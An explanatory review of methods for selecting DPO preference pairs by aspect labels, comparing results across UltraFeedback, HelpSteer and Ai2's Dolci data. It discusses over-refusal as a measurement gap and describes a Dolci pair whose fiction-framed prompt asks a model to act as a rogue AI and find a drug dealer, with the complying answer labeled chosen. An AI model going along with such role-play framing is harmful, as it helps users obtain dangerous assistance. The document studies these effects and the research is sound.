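It makes sense that one reward model does well here. Because the researchers drew each pair's aspect at random, a model trained on the pooled labels learns roughly an average of the aspects, which is also the goal in the derivation of preference divergence. The model can learn that a label for honesty contradicts what most other labels favor, even if the training data doesn't identify the label's aspect.

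The pairwise test gives a similar picture on UltraFeedback, but a different one on HelpSteer. The table shows win scores at the main budgets.

| Training data | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer | Qwen, UltraFeedback | Qwen, HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| Random | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.14 | 0.98 |
| Unified reward model | 1.18 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.05 |
| Preference divergence | 1.24 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.22 |
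| All pairs, DFPO loss | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.33 | 1.08 |

The strongest evidence for aspect labels comes from Qwen on HelpSteer. The unified filter barely improved on random selection there, with a raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 6.57% against 6.38%, and preference divergence had by far its largest lead in the pairwise test. One possible reason is that HelpSteer's attributes have less in common. In HelpSteer2, for instance, verbosity is almost unrelated to helpfulness. If the pooled labels included such attributes, a single reward model would have had to fit largely unrelated standards. Llama's results on HelpSteer are less extreme, with the unified filter achieving about half of the gain over random selection.

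The results also only partly support the argument for selecting pairs instead of training on the DFPO loss. Selection did clearly better on HelpSteer. On UltraFeedback, it did better for Llama on AlpacaEval 2, but DFPO on all pairs matched it in the pairwise test and beat it for Qwen. The errors in the estimated aspect rewards evidently didn't prevent DFPO from working.

### How much is length?

The unified filter strongly favored pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer than the rejected one. Preference divergence did too when its reward models had neither the length penalty nor length-balanced sampling. With both corrections, it showed much less of this bias.

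The uncorrected version allows a fairer comparison with the unified filter because neither corrects for length. The main remaining difference is whether the reward models treat the aspects separately. The table gives Llama's pairwise win scores when 30% of the pairs are selected, for three versions of UltraFeedback with different shares of conflicting labels.

| Selection rule | 10% conflict | 20% conflict | 30% conflict |
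|---|---|---|---|
| Unified reward model | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| Preference divergence, no length correction | 1.19 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| Preference divergence, with length correction | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.21 |

Without length correction, separating the aspects made almost no difference: the average lead over the unified filter was about 0.005 across twelve comparisons, with budgets from 20% to 50%. The three datasets share most of their content, so the comparisons aren't independent, and the pairwise judge itself may reward long answers. Still, for Llama on UltraFeedback, the length correction seems to explain most of the lead over the unified filter in this test.

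Tests of the length penalty alone support the same conclusion for Qwen on UltraFeedback. Preference divergence reached a raw win rate of 13.81% with the penalty and 11.70% without it, so it beat the unified filter's 12.01% only with the penalty. For Llama on HelpSteer, preference divergence stayed ahead without the penalty, by 6.91% to 6.58%, but that difference is fewer than three wins on a benchmark of 805 prompts.

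The Qwen result is a little surprising, because the penalty's effects on training and scoring should largely cancel out. Qwen's win rate also fell to 11.85% with an excessive penalty, about as low as with none. The reward models probably didn't fully learn to compensate for the penalty, though some of the variation could be chance.

Zhang and colleagues don't compare preference divergence with a unified reward model that uses the same length corrections, so their results don't settle how much the aspect labels add. If the unified model did as well, developers could skip the labels and keep the corrections.

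The results also depend on the budget. At 50%, the unified filter matched or slightly beat the full version of preference divergence in the pairwise test on all three UltraFeedback datasets. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge's preference for long answers and report that their method keeps its lead in length-controlled win rate. They also point out that any two rules must converge as they select more of the same data. On HelpSteer, preference divergence led in the pairwise test at every budget from 20% to 50% with both models.

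Some of the lead also depends on how the method scales the reward gaps. By default, it divides each aspect's gaps by their 0.98 quantile, which gave Qwen a win rate of 13.81% on UltraFeedback. Dividing by the largest gap instead, which lets outliers set the scale, reduced the win rate to 12.76%, and using the 0.85 quantile reduced it to 12.44%. The 0.99 quantile did slightly better than the default, at 13.94%, so the default doesn't look chosen to make the method look good. The choice of reward model mattered less. A three-billion-parameter model gave better selections than a one-billion-parameter one, but training it on more or less of the data made little difference.

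### Do aspect labels help more when there are more conflicts?

Preference divergence is meant to remove pairs whose label contradicts the other aspects, so it should be most useful when there are many such pairs. To test this, Zhang and colleagues built the three versions of UltraFeedback to differ only in the share of labels that conflict with the overall preference. Their main results use the version with the least conflict, 10%. The table shows Llama's length-controlled win rates for the versions with the least and the most conflict.

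| Training data | 10% conflict | 30% conflict | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 21.14 | 16.44 | −4.7 |
| All pairs, DFPO loss | 24.73 | 20.99 | −3.7 |
| Random 30% | 19.56 | 18.82 | −0.7 |
| Unified reward model, 30% | 23.34 | 21.76 | −1.6 |
| Preference divergence, 30% | 26.11 | 24.71 | −1.4 |

Conflicting labels clearly hurt a model trained on all the pairs. At the highest conflict level, Llama did better with a random 30% of the pairs than with all of them. It also did worse when trained on the pooled aspect labels than on overall labels, which had given 19.96%. A developer who collects labels for single aspects therefore needs a way to handle conflicts, or the model may turn out worse than one trained on overall labels.

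However, the advantage of preference divergence may not come from the aspects. It led the unified filter by 2.8 points at 10% conflict and by 3.0 points at 30%. In the pairwise test, its lead was 0.06 at 10% conflict and 0.04 at both higher levels. If the lead came mainly from catching conflicts that a single reward model misses, it should have grown as conflicts tripled. More likely, both methods catch most conflicts, and something else, such as length correction, accounts for the lead.

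DFPO lost much more than selection did, which is some evidence for dropping conflicting pairs entirely instead of giving them a low weight.

### Predicted aspects against real ratings

The original datasets contain ratings for every aspect, so the researchers could also calculate preference divergence directly from those ratings and check how much worse the reward models' predictions are.

Selecting data with predicted ratings instead of real ones seems to lose very little. For Llama on UltraFeedback, selection from real ratings gave length-controlled win rates of 25.38% at 10% conflict and 24.96% at 30%, compared with 26.11% and 24.71% for selection from predictions. On HelpSteer, the figures were 12.41% and 12.13%. The real ratings take only a few values, so many pairs are tied, whereas a reward model's scores can rank pairs more finely. That may make up for the errors in the predictions.

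This is good evidence for one of the method's practical claims, that developers who have decided to collect aspect labels can select data about as well with one label per pair as with ratings of every answer on every aspect. The comparison is less useful for deciding whether to collect aspect labels at all.

Selection from real ratings provides another test of that question, because it uses no reward model and so avoids that source of length bias. For Llama on UltraFeedback, its lead over the unified filter in length-controlled win rate grew from 2.0 points at 10% conflict to 3.2 points at 30%. But at 10% conflict, its raw win rate was 0.8 points lower than the filter's. It also used much more information than the filter. The gap between two answers' mean ratings contains most of that information, so selecting pairs by that gap alone might have worked equally well.

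Developers who have every rating can also relabel pairs instead of dropping them. When each UltraFeedback pair was relabeled by its mean rating, Llama trained on the full dataset reached a length-controlled win rate of 22.21%. This was about a point higher than with the pooled labels, but well below the result of selecting pairs by either form of preference divergence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that even consistently labeled data contain pairs that are ambiguous or too difficult for the model. The reported comparisons don't include training on a selected subset of the relabeled pairs, which would be the obvious choice for developers with all the ratings.

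### Which pairs should be dropped?

The researchers also reversed the rule, training on the pairs it is designed to exclude. These were the 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with the most positive preference divergence, where the other aspects most strongly favor the rejected answer. The researchers also tried the middle 30% of the ranking. The table gives Llama's pairwise win scores. The starting model, before preference training, scored 0.64.

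| Pairs selected | 10% conflict | 20% conflict | 30% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive PD | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Random | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Middle of the ranking | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| Most negative PD (the method) | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.21 |

Training on the pairs with the most positive preference divergence left Llama slightly below its starting point at 10% conflict and far below it at 30%. Deng and colleagues saw similar damage when they trained on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins, so harmful pairs can be found with a ranking that doesn't use aspect labels.

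The odd result is at 10% conflict, where Llama gained nothing from training on the reversed selection. That selection contains 30% of the dataset, so at most a third of its labels can be explicit conflicts, and the rest didn't contradict the overall preference. DPO gives more weight to labels that contradict what a model has learned, so a minority of bad labels could have canceled out the rest. The reversed rule may also favor pairs with short chosen answers, which would teach the model to write answers that the judge likes less.

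Pairs from the middle of the ranking did better than random ones at all three conflict levels. They achieved half of the method's gain over random selection at 10% conflict and about three quarters at 30%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding the worst pairs, and less from finding those on which the aspects agree most. With half the dataset selected, the middle pairs scored between 1.20 and 1.22, almost as high as the method's own selection. This weakens the case for the specific selection rule based on the theorems, but not for using the ranking as a filter.

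### A test at Taobao Live

The researchers, several of whom work at Alibaba, also tried the method on data from Taobao Live, the company's livestream shopping service. They defined four aspects for the task, chosen to be compatible with one another, and collected about 30,000 pairs with aspect labels. The win scores below use the model before preference training as the baseline, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.

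| Pairs selected | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive PD | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Random | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.32 |
| Middle of the ranking | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| Most negative PD (the method) | 1.43 | 1.45 | 1.53 |

Training on all the pairs scored 1.33. Selecting pairs by preference divergence beat that with 30% of the data, or about 9,000 pairs, and it beat both random and middle selection at every budget. This suggests the method isn't limited to public chat datasets. This is also the only test in which researchers collected aspect labels for the purpose instead of simulating them from existing ratings.

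The table doesn't include a unified reward model, though, so it can't show that the aspect labels were responsible. The scores for random selection are also uneven, with 40% of the pairs doing better than both 50% and the full dataset. Differences of around 0.05 in this test may well be noise, but the method's lead over random selection is larger.

### How far the results reach

The simulated datasets are easier than many real ones in one important respect. The researchers drew each pair's aspect at random, so the honesty and helpfulness labels cover the same kinds of prompts, and a reward model trained on one group can easily score the other. Developers often collect labels for different aspects on different prompts, such as safety labels on harmful requests and correctness labels on science questions. A safety model would then have to score science answers unlike anything in its training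 data. The tests on public datasets barely test this kind of prediction.

Language models also did much of the judging. GPT-4 wrote UltraFeedback's ratings, and GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, judged the AlpacaEval 2 answers. If the two share preferences that people don't, selecting pairs that strongly reflect those preferences would raise the score without making the answers better for users. The HelpSteer results partly address this concern, because people rated the answers in that dataset and preference divergence still performed better. But language models still judged the trained models' answers, and Llama's raw win rate was only 7.55% after selection. Both test models had seven or eight billion parameters. A larger model might learn more from the pairs that these models couldn't use, as Gao and colleagues' experiments with difficult pairs suggest.

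The evaluations measured overall preference and did not report results for each aspect, which is perhaps the most important omission for alignment. Suppose one answer admits that the model doesn't know something, and another is less honest but confident and apparently helpful. An honesty label would favor the first answer. If the reward models for the other aspects score the second higher, preference divergence drops the pair. Repeated over thousands of pairs, this could leave a model with few examples in which the honest answer is preferred despite scoring lower on other aspects. A higher win rate wouldn't reveal the problem, but testing honesty before and after selection would. The same applies to safety, which wasn't among UltraFeedback's or HelpSteer's aspects.

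No other group appears to have published a replication. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), the closest study in its choice of datasets, compared five public collections of preference pairs, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. It found that filtering with a reward model improved DPO on most benchmarks for models from the same Llama and Qwen families. That result supports the larger part of the gain, which one reward model can deliver, but the study didn't test preference divergence.

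Kim and colleagues included preference divergence in their comparison on Anthropic's HH data, where it had no consistent advantage over BeeS, which needs no aspect labels. But HH distinguishes only helpfulness from harmlessness, so it provides little information for a method designed for several aspects.

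## Two other uses of several labels: agreement between objectives and checklists

Selection by preference divergence drops pairs whose aspect labels disagree. That makes sense if one of the labels is wrong, but sometimes one answer is better in one respect and worse in another, and both labels are right.

The clearest conflicts between objectives involve safety. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal consequences, while the other is complete and well organized. The complete answer is more helpful if judged only on how well it does what the user asked, but the refusal is better if judged on harm, and more careful labeling would not remove this conflict.

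### Conflicts that are not mistakes

Dai and colleagues had crowd workers check each of two answers against 14 categories of harm, then rank them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. When they gave a single overall preference instead, they agreed 61.7% of the time.

HelpSteer2's annotators showed no such advantage for separate attributes. The difference may depend on what annotators have to judge when they give an overall label. Someone comparing the two answers about serial killers has to weigh harm against help, and careful people can weigh them differently, so part of the disagreement in a single label is about the trade-off itself.

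Such pairs are common in safety data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, counted conflicts in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two labels favored different answers in 53.8% of the pairs. In HelpSteer, the labels conflicted in 11.9% of pairs for three attributes and 17.9% for all five.

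With only two aspects, preference divergence is the reward gap on the other aspect with its sign reversed. The serial-killer pair therefore has a positive score whichever of its two labels the dataset contains, and the rule drops it. A model can still learn from the remaining pairs that a refusal with an explanation beats a curt one, but not that a refusal should beat a competent answer to a dangerous request, because in every such pair the refusal is less helpful. Dropping the conflicting pairs thus obscures trade-offs that depend on context. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of alignment data, warns that a single combined label has the same effect.

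Zhang and colleagues could reply that their definition of a conflict covers disagreements that arise mainly from poor data. On that reading, nobody should apply the method to helpfulness and harmlessness. But the score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of conflict, so the developer has to know beforehand which is more common.

### Training on both labels

Developers can also keep the conflicting pairs and decide in advance which objective takes priority. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a "cost model" on the harmlessness labels, then used reinforcement learning to solve

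$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0.$$

Here $J_R$ is the average helpfulness reward of the model's answers, and $J_C$ is their average cost plus a constant that sets how strict the limit is. During training, the penalty for harm grows while the answers exceed the limit and shrinks once they meet it. Both labels on the serial-killer pair are useful because each trains a different model, and the constraint determines which takes priority. After three rounds, with new adversarial prompts added during the process, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%.

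Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, released a larger dataset that has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as a single label that combines them. They trained three Llama-based models each way and measured win rates against the original models. For the newest of the three, the combined label gave win rates of 82.5% on helpfulness and 86.8% on harmlessness, and the separate labels gave 87.8% and 92.5%. Win rates were higher with the separate labels for all three models, though the difference on harmlessness was only 0.4 points for the oldest. However, they used the constrained method with the separate labels and ordinary reinforcement learning with the combined one, so the algorithm may explain part of the difference.

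### Keeping only pairs without conflict

Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, go the other way and train only on pairs where every objective favors the same answer. The details and results here come from the final version, *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (2026). With $k$ objectives, a pair is reward-consistent if

$$r_j(x,y_w) > r_j(x,y_l) \quad \text{for every } j = 1, \dots, k.$$

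Only the signs of the gaps matter, not their sizes. Xu and colleagues found that 60% of HelpSteer2's pairs fail this test for helpfulness and harmlessness. That figure probably overstates the conflict, because most of those prompts are probably innocuous. When both answers are harmless, which one gets the higher harmlessness score is close to random, and random ordering alone would make half the pairs fail.

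The theoretical argument starts from the loss of Zhou and colleagues, which also underlies preference divergence. Take a pair labeled for objective 1, and let $g_2$ be its reward gap on objective 2. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and $h$ again for an answer's log-ratio, the gradient is

$$-\frac{\beta}{w_1}\,\sigma\Big(\frac{w_2\, g_2 - m}{w_1}\Big)\,\nabla_\theta\big[h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big].$$

As in the DFPO loss, the second objective changes only the size of the update, which grows when both objectives favor the chosen answer and shrinks when they disagree. Xu and colleagues treat this shrinking as a pull in the opposite direction and call it a conflict. They prove that, with two objectives, a pair has no conflict if and only if it is reward-consistent.

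The proof is correct for two objectives, but its result is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that consistent pairs ensure improvement on every objective. The proof describes the weight of one pair under one particular loss and doesn't show how training on many such pairs with ordinary DPO changes a model's answers elsewhere.

With three or more objectives, the gradient argument no longer justifies requiring all of them to agree. Xu and colleagues write that the same logic carries over, but the weight then depends on the weighted sum of the other gaps. If those gaps are +1 and −0.4 and count equally, the sum is positive and the weight rises, although the pair is not reward-consistent. The argument instead supports the consensus rule of Zhang and colleagues, which adds up the other gaps.

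### Selecting pairs and building new ones

To test the rule as a filter, Xu and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model for harmlessness and then for helpfulness, using different parts of a 10,000-pair sample of UltraFeedback in the second stage. The harmless rate is the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a safety classifier accepted. The win rate, also a percentage, is measured against the model before any preference training, with GPT-4o as judge and no correction for length.

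| Pairs used in the second stage | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| All | 56.5 | 72.3 |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1 | 74.1 |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0 | 43.4 |

Filtering protected harmlessness completely but kept only about a fifth of the gain in helpfulness. Some of the protection may come from training on less data, and a comparison with a random subset of the same size would have shown how much. But training on the inconsistent pairs, which were also a subset, did more damage than training on the full sample, so the choice of pairs matters.

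Xu and colleagues suspect that too few pairs passed the filter, so their main method builds new ones. For each prompt, the fine-tuned model writes eight more answers, which with the original two gives 45 possible pairs. Reward models score every answer on every objective, and the method keeps the consistent pair with the largest gap. Even if the scores on four objectives were unrelated, one answer would beat the other on all four in about one pair in eight, so most prompts should yield a consistent pair. Sampling added about 15 minutes to a 40-minute training run.

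They then trained a model on both objectives at once, with prompts from UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. One baseline uses the same new answers but pairs the answer with the highest average reward with the one with the lowest, whether or not the objectives agree.

| Training data | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 56.2 | 71.1 |
| Original pairs, loss of Zhou and colleagues | 69.4 | 75.0 |
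| New answers, largest average gap | 94.0 | 70.1 |
| New answers, largest average gap among consistent pairs | 96.3 | 77.0 |

The 23.07% improvement in the abstract is the percentage-point rise in the mean of the two columns from the first row to the last. Harmlessness rose by 40 points and helpfulness by 6. Using new answers ranked by their average reward gave 18.4 of the 23.1 points, so the agreement requirement contributed about a fifth of the gain.

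That last fifth seems fairly reliable. It came mostly from helpfulness, which rose by 6.9 points with Llama and by 13.5 in the same comparison with a Mistral model. This may be because a very large harmlessness gap can dominate an average, which leads the baseline to pick pairs whose chosen answer is less helpful, while the agreement requirement excludes those pairs. However, both methods score each objective separately, so the comparison shows the value of requiring agreement instead of averaging, but not whether separate labels are better than a single overall label.

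Requiring agreement between objectives doesn't remove the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. In the two-stage setup on HelpSteer2, choosing new pairs purely by their helpfulness gap gave a harmless rate of 70.0% and a win rate of 69.6%. Requiring agreement raised the harmless rate to 84.2% but lowered the win rate to 62.9%. On UltraFeedback, Xu and colleagues shifted the balance back toward helpfulness by adding mildly inconsistent pairs to the consistent ones. At 10%, helpfulness rose from 71.1% to 73.0% and harmlessness fell from 84.4% to 82.1%. At 20%, harmlessness dropped to 75.0%.

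These results partly answer the objection about lost trade-offs. In the two-stage setup, the method leaves the harmlessness data unfiltered, so the model can still learn to refuse from pairs like the serial-killer one. When the model learns both objectives at once, it never trains on such pairs but still refuses harmful requests, presumably because some of the new answers are both safer and better than the unsafe ones. But the safety test contains only plainly harmful requests, so a model that refuses too readily would score well. The test doesn't cover requests that merely look dangerous, where a model has to judge how much risk is worth accepting.

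### Writing an answer that beats both

Li and colleagues think there are too many conflicting pairs to throw away. They trained models on equally large samples in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs were conflicting. Models trained on more conflicting pairs did worse on both objectives. With one of the two training methods, the model trained on 90% conflicting pairs was little better than a model with no preference training.

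The same experiment gives the best direct evidence for the objection. These training methods let a developer choose how much weight each objective gets. Changing the weights had less effect on models trained on fewer conflicting pairs, and the range between the most helpful and the most cautious model narrowed. Li and colleagues suggest that removing conflicts makes the data less varied. The narrower range is also what one would expect if conflicting pairs contain real information about the trade-off, since only in those pairs is the response that is better on one objective worse on another.

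Their own solution is to generate a third answer that is better than both originals on every objective, and to train the model to prefer it to each of them. They train one model per objective, sample answers from mixtures of these models, and have the models criticize and rewrite the answers. They keep an answer only if it outscores both originals on every objective and on several mixtures of the objectives. They obtained 2,102 such answers from 2,500 BeaverTails pairs.

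Models trained this way combined helpfulness and harmlessness better than models trained with the comparison methods. But when separate reward models scored the new BeaverTails answers, these were much less harmful than the originals and slightly less helpful, on average, than the more helpful original. The new answers therefore seemed better on every objective partly because the same scores had been used to select them. Some requests probably have no answer that is better on every objective. For example, if one answer explains how to become a serial killer, a harmless answer can't explain it more fully.

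### Criteria written for each prompt

Helpfulness and harmlessness apply to every prompt, but Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, write a new checklist of criteria for each prompt. For the request to explain the Moon's phases in a single sentence, the criteria might be that the answer is one sentence long and that it mentions the changing view of the Moon's sunlit half.

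To write the checklists, they had four small models answer each of 130,000 real user requests. A model with 72 billion parameters then read these answers, which varied in quality, wrote yes-or-no questions covering the ways an answer could fail, and gave each question a weight. They also added to every checklist a requirement that the answer be relevant and suitable in tone, because early models had learned to write overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself.

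The model to be trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each request. The large model scored each answer on every item 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a short program could check an item exactly, such as whether a certain word appears, they included its result in the average. The answer with the higher weighted mean became the chosen answer. The researchers then kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any single item and trained the model on them with DPO. They call this procedure reinforcement learning.

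The table compares this with other ways of labeling the same kind of pairs. InFoBench and FollowBench measure the share of a prompt's requirements that an answer meets. The last two columns are win rates. All figures are percentages.

| Source of the labels | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
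| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Large model, one overall score | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Large model, UltraFeedback's four aspects | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| Large model, checklists | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Only checklists improved the model on every benchmark, including a fifth for format instructions. On FollowBench, the share of prompts for which the model met every requirement rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. The title is somewhat overstated, since the Skywork reward model did better on both tests of general chat.

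The comparison between one overall score and a checklist is the most useful for seeing what separate labels add, because the same large model did the judging. Checklists won on all four benchmarks, by 2.9 to 8.0 points. The overall score often failed to separate the answers at all. In one example, the judge gave 100 both to a correct Spanish translation and to a string of gibberish in several languages. UltraFeedback's four aspects also beat the overall score on three of the four benchmarks. But the checklist version also had the program checks and the extra requirement, so not all of its lead comes from splitting up the judgment.

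Viswanathan and colleagues found that selecting pairs by their largest single difference added almost nothing over selecting by the difference in overall checklist score. They got nearly the same results with both filters when they discarded 20% or 40% of the pairs, and concluded that the labels matter more than the filter. When they discarded 90%, performance fell sharply with both.

That collapse seems to contradict Deng and colleagues, who got good results from a tenth of UltraFeedback. Viswanathan and colleagues take it as a sign that a model needs some of the harder pairs, but the model may just have been trained too little. They trained in batches of 1,024 pairs for two passes, and if they kept those settings, a tenth of the data would have allowed only about 25 updates.

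Checklists are a poor guide to safety. On the safety part of RewardBench, they picked the better answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork, because criteria drawn from a request mostly measure whether an answer fulfills it. A checklist for the serial-killer question would probably favor the harmful answer by a wide margin. Viswanathan and colleagues removed toxic conversations from their data and warn that checklists are no substitute for safety training.

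A weighted mean can also hide a failure on one item behind good scores on the others. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) addresses this in reinforcement learning with up to 17 separate rewards per answer. It maximizes roughly the mean reward minus a penalty for the variance between rewards, so an answer with scores of 6, 6 and 6 beats one with 9, 9 and 0. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark graded by rubrics, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.254 with this objective and 0.207 with another multi-reward method, averaged over five runs. RVPO changes the rewards instead of selecting pairs, but a selection rule could apply the same penalty to the gaps between two answers' scores.

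### Three rules, three different choices

The consensus rule of Zhang and colleagues, the agreement rule of Xu and colleagues, and the single-difference rule of Viswanathan and colleagues can each choose a different pair from the same data. The table shows invented gaps between the chosen and rejected answers, on a scale from −1 to 1, for three pairs labeled for truthfulness.

| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
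|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (the label) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Instruction following | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Honesty | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Helpfulness | +0.7 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Preference divergence | −1.2 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| All aspects agree? | No | Yes | No |
| Largest single difference | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Rule that puts it first | Consensus | Agreement | Single difference |

In pair A, the chosen answer is clearly more honest and helpful but runs slightly over a length limit. The consensus rule accepts that small loss, while the agreement rule rejects the pair because of it. In pair B, the chosen answer is a little better in every way. Pair B is the only pair that passes the agreement rule, and the single-difference rule ranks it last.

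Pair C contains a true answer and a false one that is tidier and reads a little better. Developers who care about truthfulness might want this pair most, yet the consensus rule and the agreement rule both put it last or exclude it. The single-difference rule ranks it first, but would also do so if the 0.9 were a scoring error, because one wrong score is enough to get a pair selected. The agreement rule can lose a good pair to a single scoring error, and this risk grows with every aspect added. The consensus rule is the least sensitive to a single mistake because it spreads the decision over several scores.

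The choice of rule therefore depends on why the aspects disagree. The consensus rule is the safest of the three if most conflicts are errors, but none of them can determine which answer should be preferred when the conflicts are real trade-offs. The consensus and agreement rules both drop the serial-killer pair, and a checklist could keep it with the harmful answer marked as chosen. To teach a model to refuse, a developer has to set the priority explicitly, for instance by labeling the safe answer as chosen whenever the other one is dangerous, and exempt those pairs from the filter.

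## Tracing unwanted behavior to pairs in Olmo's preference data

Rules that select pairs by aspect can only use aspects that someone has labeled. Preference pairs also teach models behaviors that nobody rated, such as inventing web links. In 2026, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, looked for such effects in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading text. They used public datasets from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit lab that publishes the training data, recipes and intermediate versions of its Olmo language models.

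### How Ai2 built Dolci's pairs

Dolci is Ai2's post-training data for Olmo 3. Its preference set for the Instruct models contains 259,922 pairs. About a tenth of the prompts come from safety datasets, and 22,303 come from UltraFeedback.

Many of Dolci's labels are based on which model wrote each answer, not on a judge's rating. A large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote the chosen answer and a small one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote the rejected answer, on the assumption that the larger model usually does better. The method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which found that DPO improves a model more as the quality gap between the two answers grows, until the gains level off.

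For other pairs, GPT-4.1 graded answers from a pool of models, much as GPT-4 had done for UltraFeedback. Models trained on Ai2's first version of these pairs did worse than models trained on its older preference data. The developers suspected that nearly all the answers were too good to differ much, so they included answers from weaker models and used the worst answer in each group as the rejected one. Models trained on the new pairs did better than those trained on the older data, and combining the new pairs with the size-based pairs worked better still. In the chat pairs, Ai2 limited the difference in length between the two answers to 100 tokens.

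This fits the evidence from Melikidze and colleagues that DPO needs contrast between answers. But the size-based method doesn't help every model. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from the same two Qwen models changed the average benchmark scores of models with one to seven billion parameters by less than one point.

A size-based label also doesn't depend on what the answers contain. If the small model refuses a dangerous request and the large one complies, the large model's answer becomes the chosen one unless a later filter removes the pair.

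### More capable but less safe

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after DPO. One was Llama 3.1 8B, which they had first fine-tuned on Dolci's example answers. DPO on Dolci's pairs raised its average accuracy on 17 reasoning and knowledge tests from 40.4% to 43.4%, but also raised its rate of harmful responses on safety tests from 15.7% to 21.7%. Two Olmo models and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* independently found that safety-related values in Olmo 3 7B grew stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO.

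Some of the responsible pairs present a harmful request as fiction. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes one whose prompt is set in a world without ethics and asks the model to act as a rogue AI and find a dealer who sells a certain substance in discreet packaging. The chosen answer goes along with the request, and the rejected one refuses.

However, DPO also made the models more willing to answer harmless requests. The Llama model answered 88.8% of a set of harmless prompts before DPO and 98.8% afterward. Part of the safety loss therefore comes from a general shift toward compliance, much of which users would welcome. A good fix has to restore refusals of dangerous requests while keeping the models willing to answer harmless ones.

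### Reading concepts from activations

Bhalla and colleagues wanted to find out, before training, what a model would learn from the pairs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a language model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as refusals, Christian scripture or bold text. Their dictionary had about 65,000 features, with roughly 128 active at each token.

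Single features are often too narrow to describe a behavior, so the researchers grouped those that tend to be active together into 814 clusters. For pair $i$ and feature cluster $R_m$, they calculated

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g \in R_m}\big(c_{i,g} - r_{i,g}\big),$$

where $c_{i,g}$ is 1 if feature $g$ is active on more than 1% of the chosen answer's tokens and 0 otherwise, and $r_{i,g}$ is the same for the rejected answer. Suppose a refusal cluster has ten features. If six are active only in the rejected answer, one only in the chosen answer and three in both, the score is $(1-6)/10 = -0.5$, which means that the label favors the answer with less refusal in it.

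The researchers also sorted the pairs into 512 groups by topic, using the features present in either answer. The sorting ignores which answer is chosen, so it doesn't build the result into the groups. They then subtracted the average score outside a group from the average inside it:

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \text{mean of } u_{i,m} \text{ in group } k \;-\; \text{mean of } u_{i,m} \text{ elsewhere}.$$

Without the subtraction, a dataset with longer chosen answers would seem to favor almost every concept, because longer answers activate more features. If the refusal score averages −0.5 for pairs about weapons and −0.05 for other pairs, the difference of −0.45 suggests that training will weaken refusals about weapons.

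To filter out chance differences, the researchers split the data in half and kept only differences with the same sign in both halves. A chance difference would pass that check about half the time, but they also applied a stricter test by ranking the differences by the smaller of their values in the two halves. GPT-5 mini described what the clusters had in common, and the researchers read examples to check the descriptions.

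A second version of the method first groups prompts that activate similar features, then looks for concepts that the chosen answers to those prompts express more or less than usual. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice.

### How well the predictions matched

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the Llama model on Dolci and compared its answers before and after DPO. Across feature clusters, the predicted changes accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). For the version that starts from prompts, the figure was 58%. They expected this lower figure because many prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, often too few to change the model noticeably.

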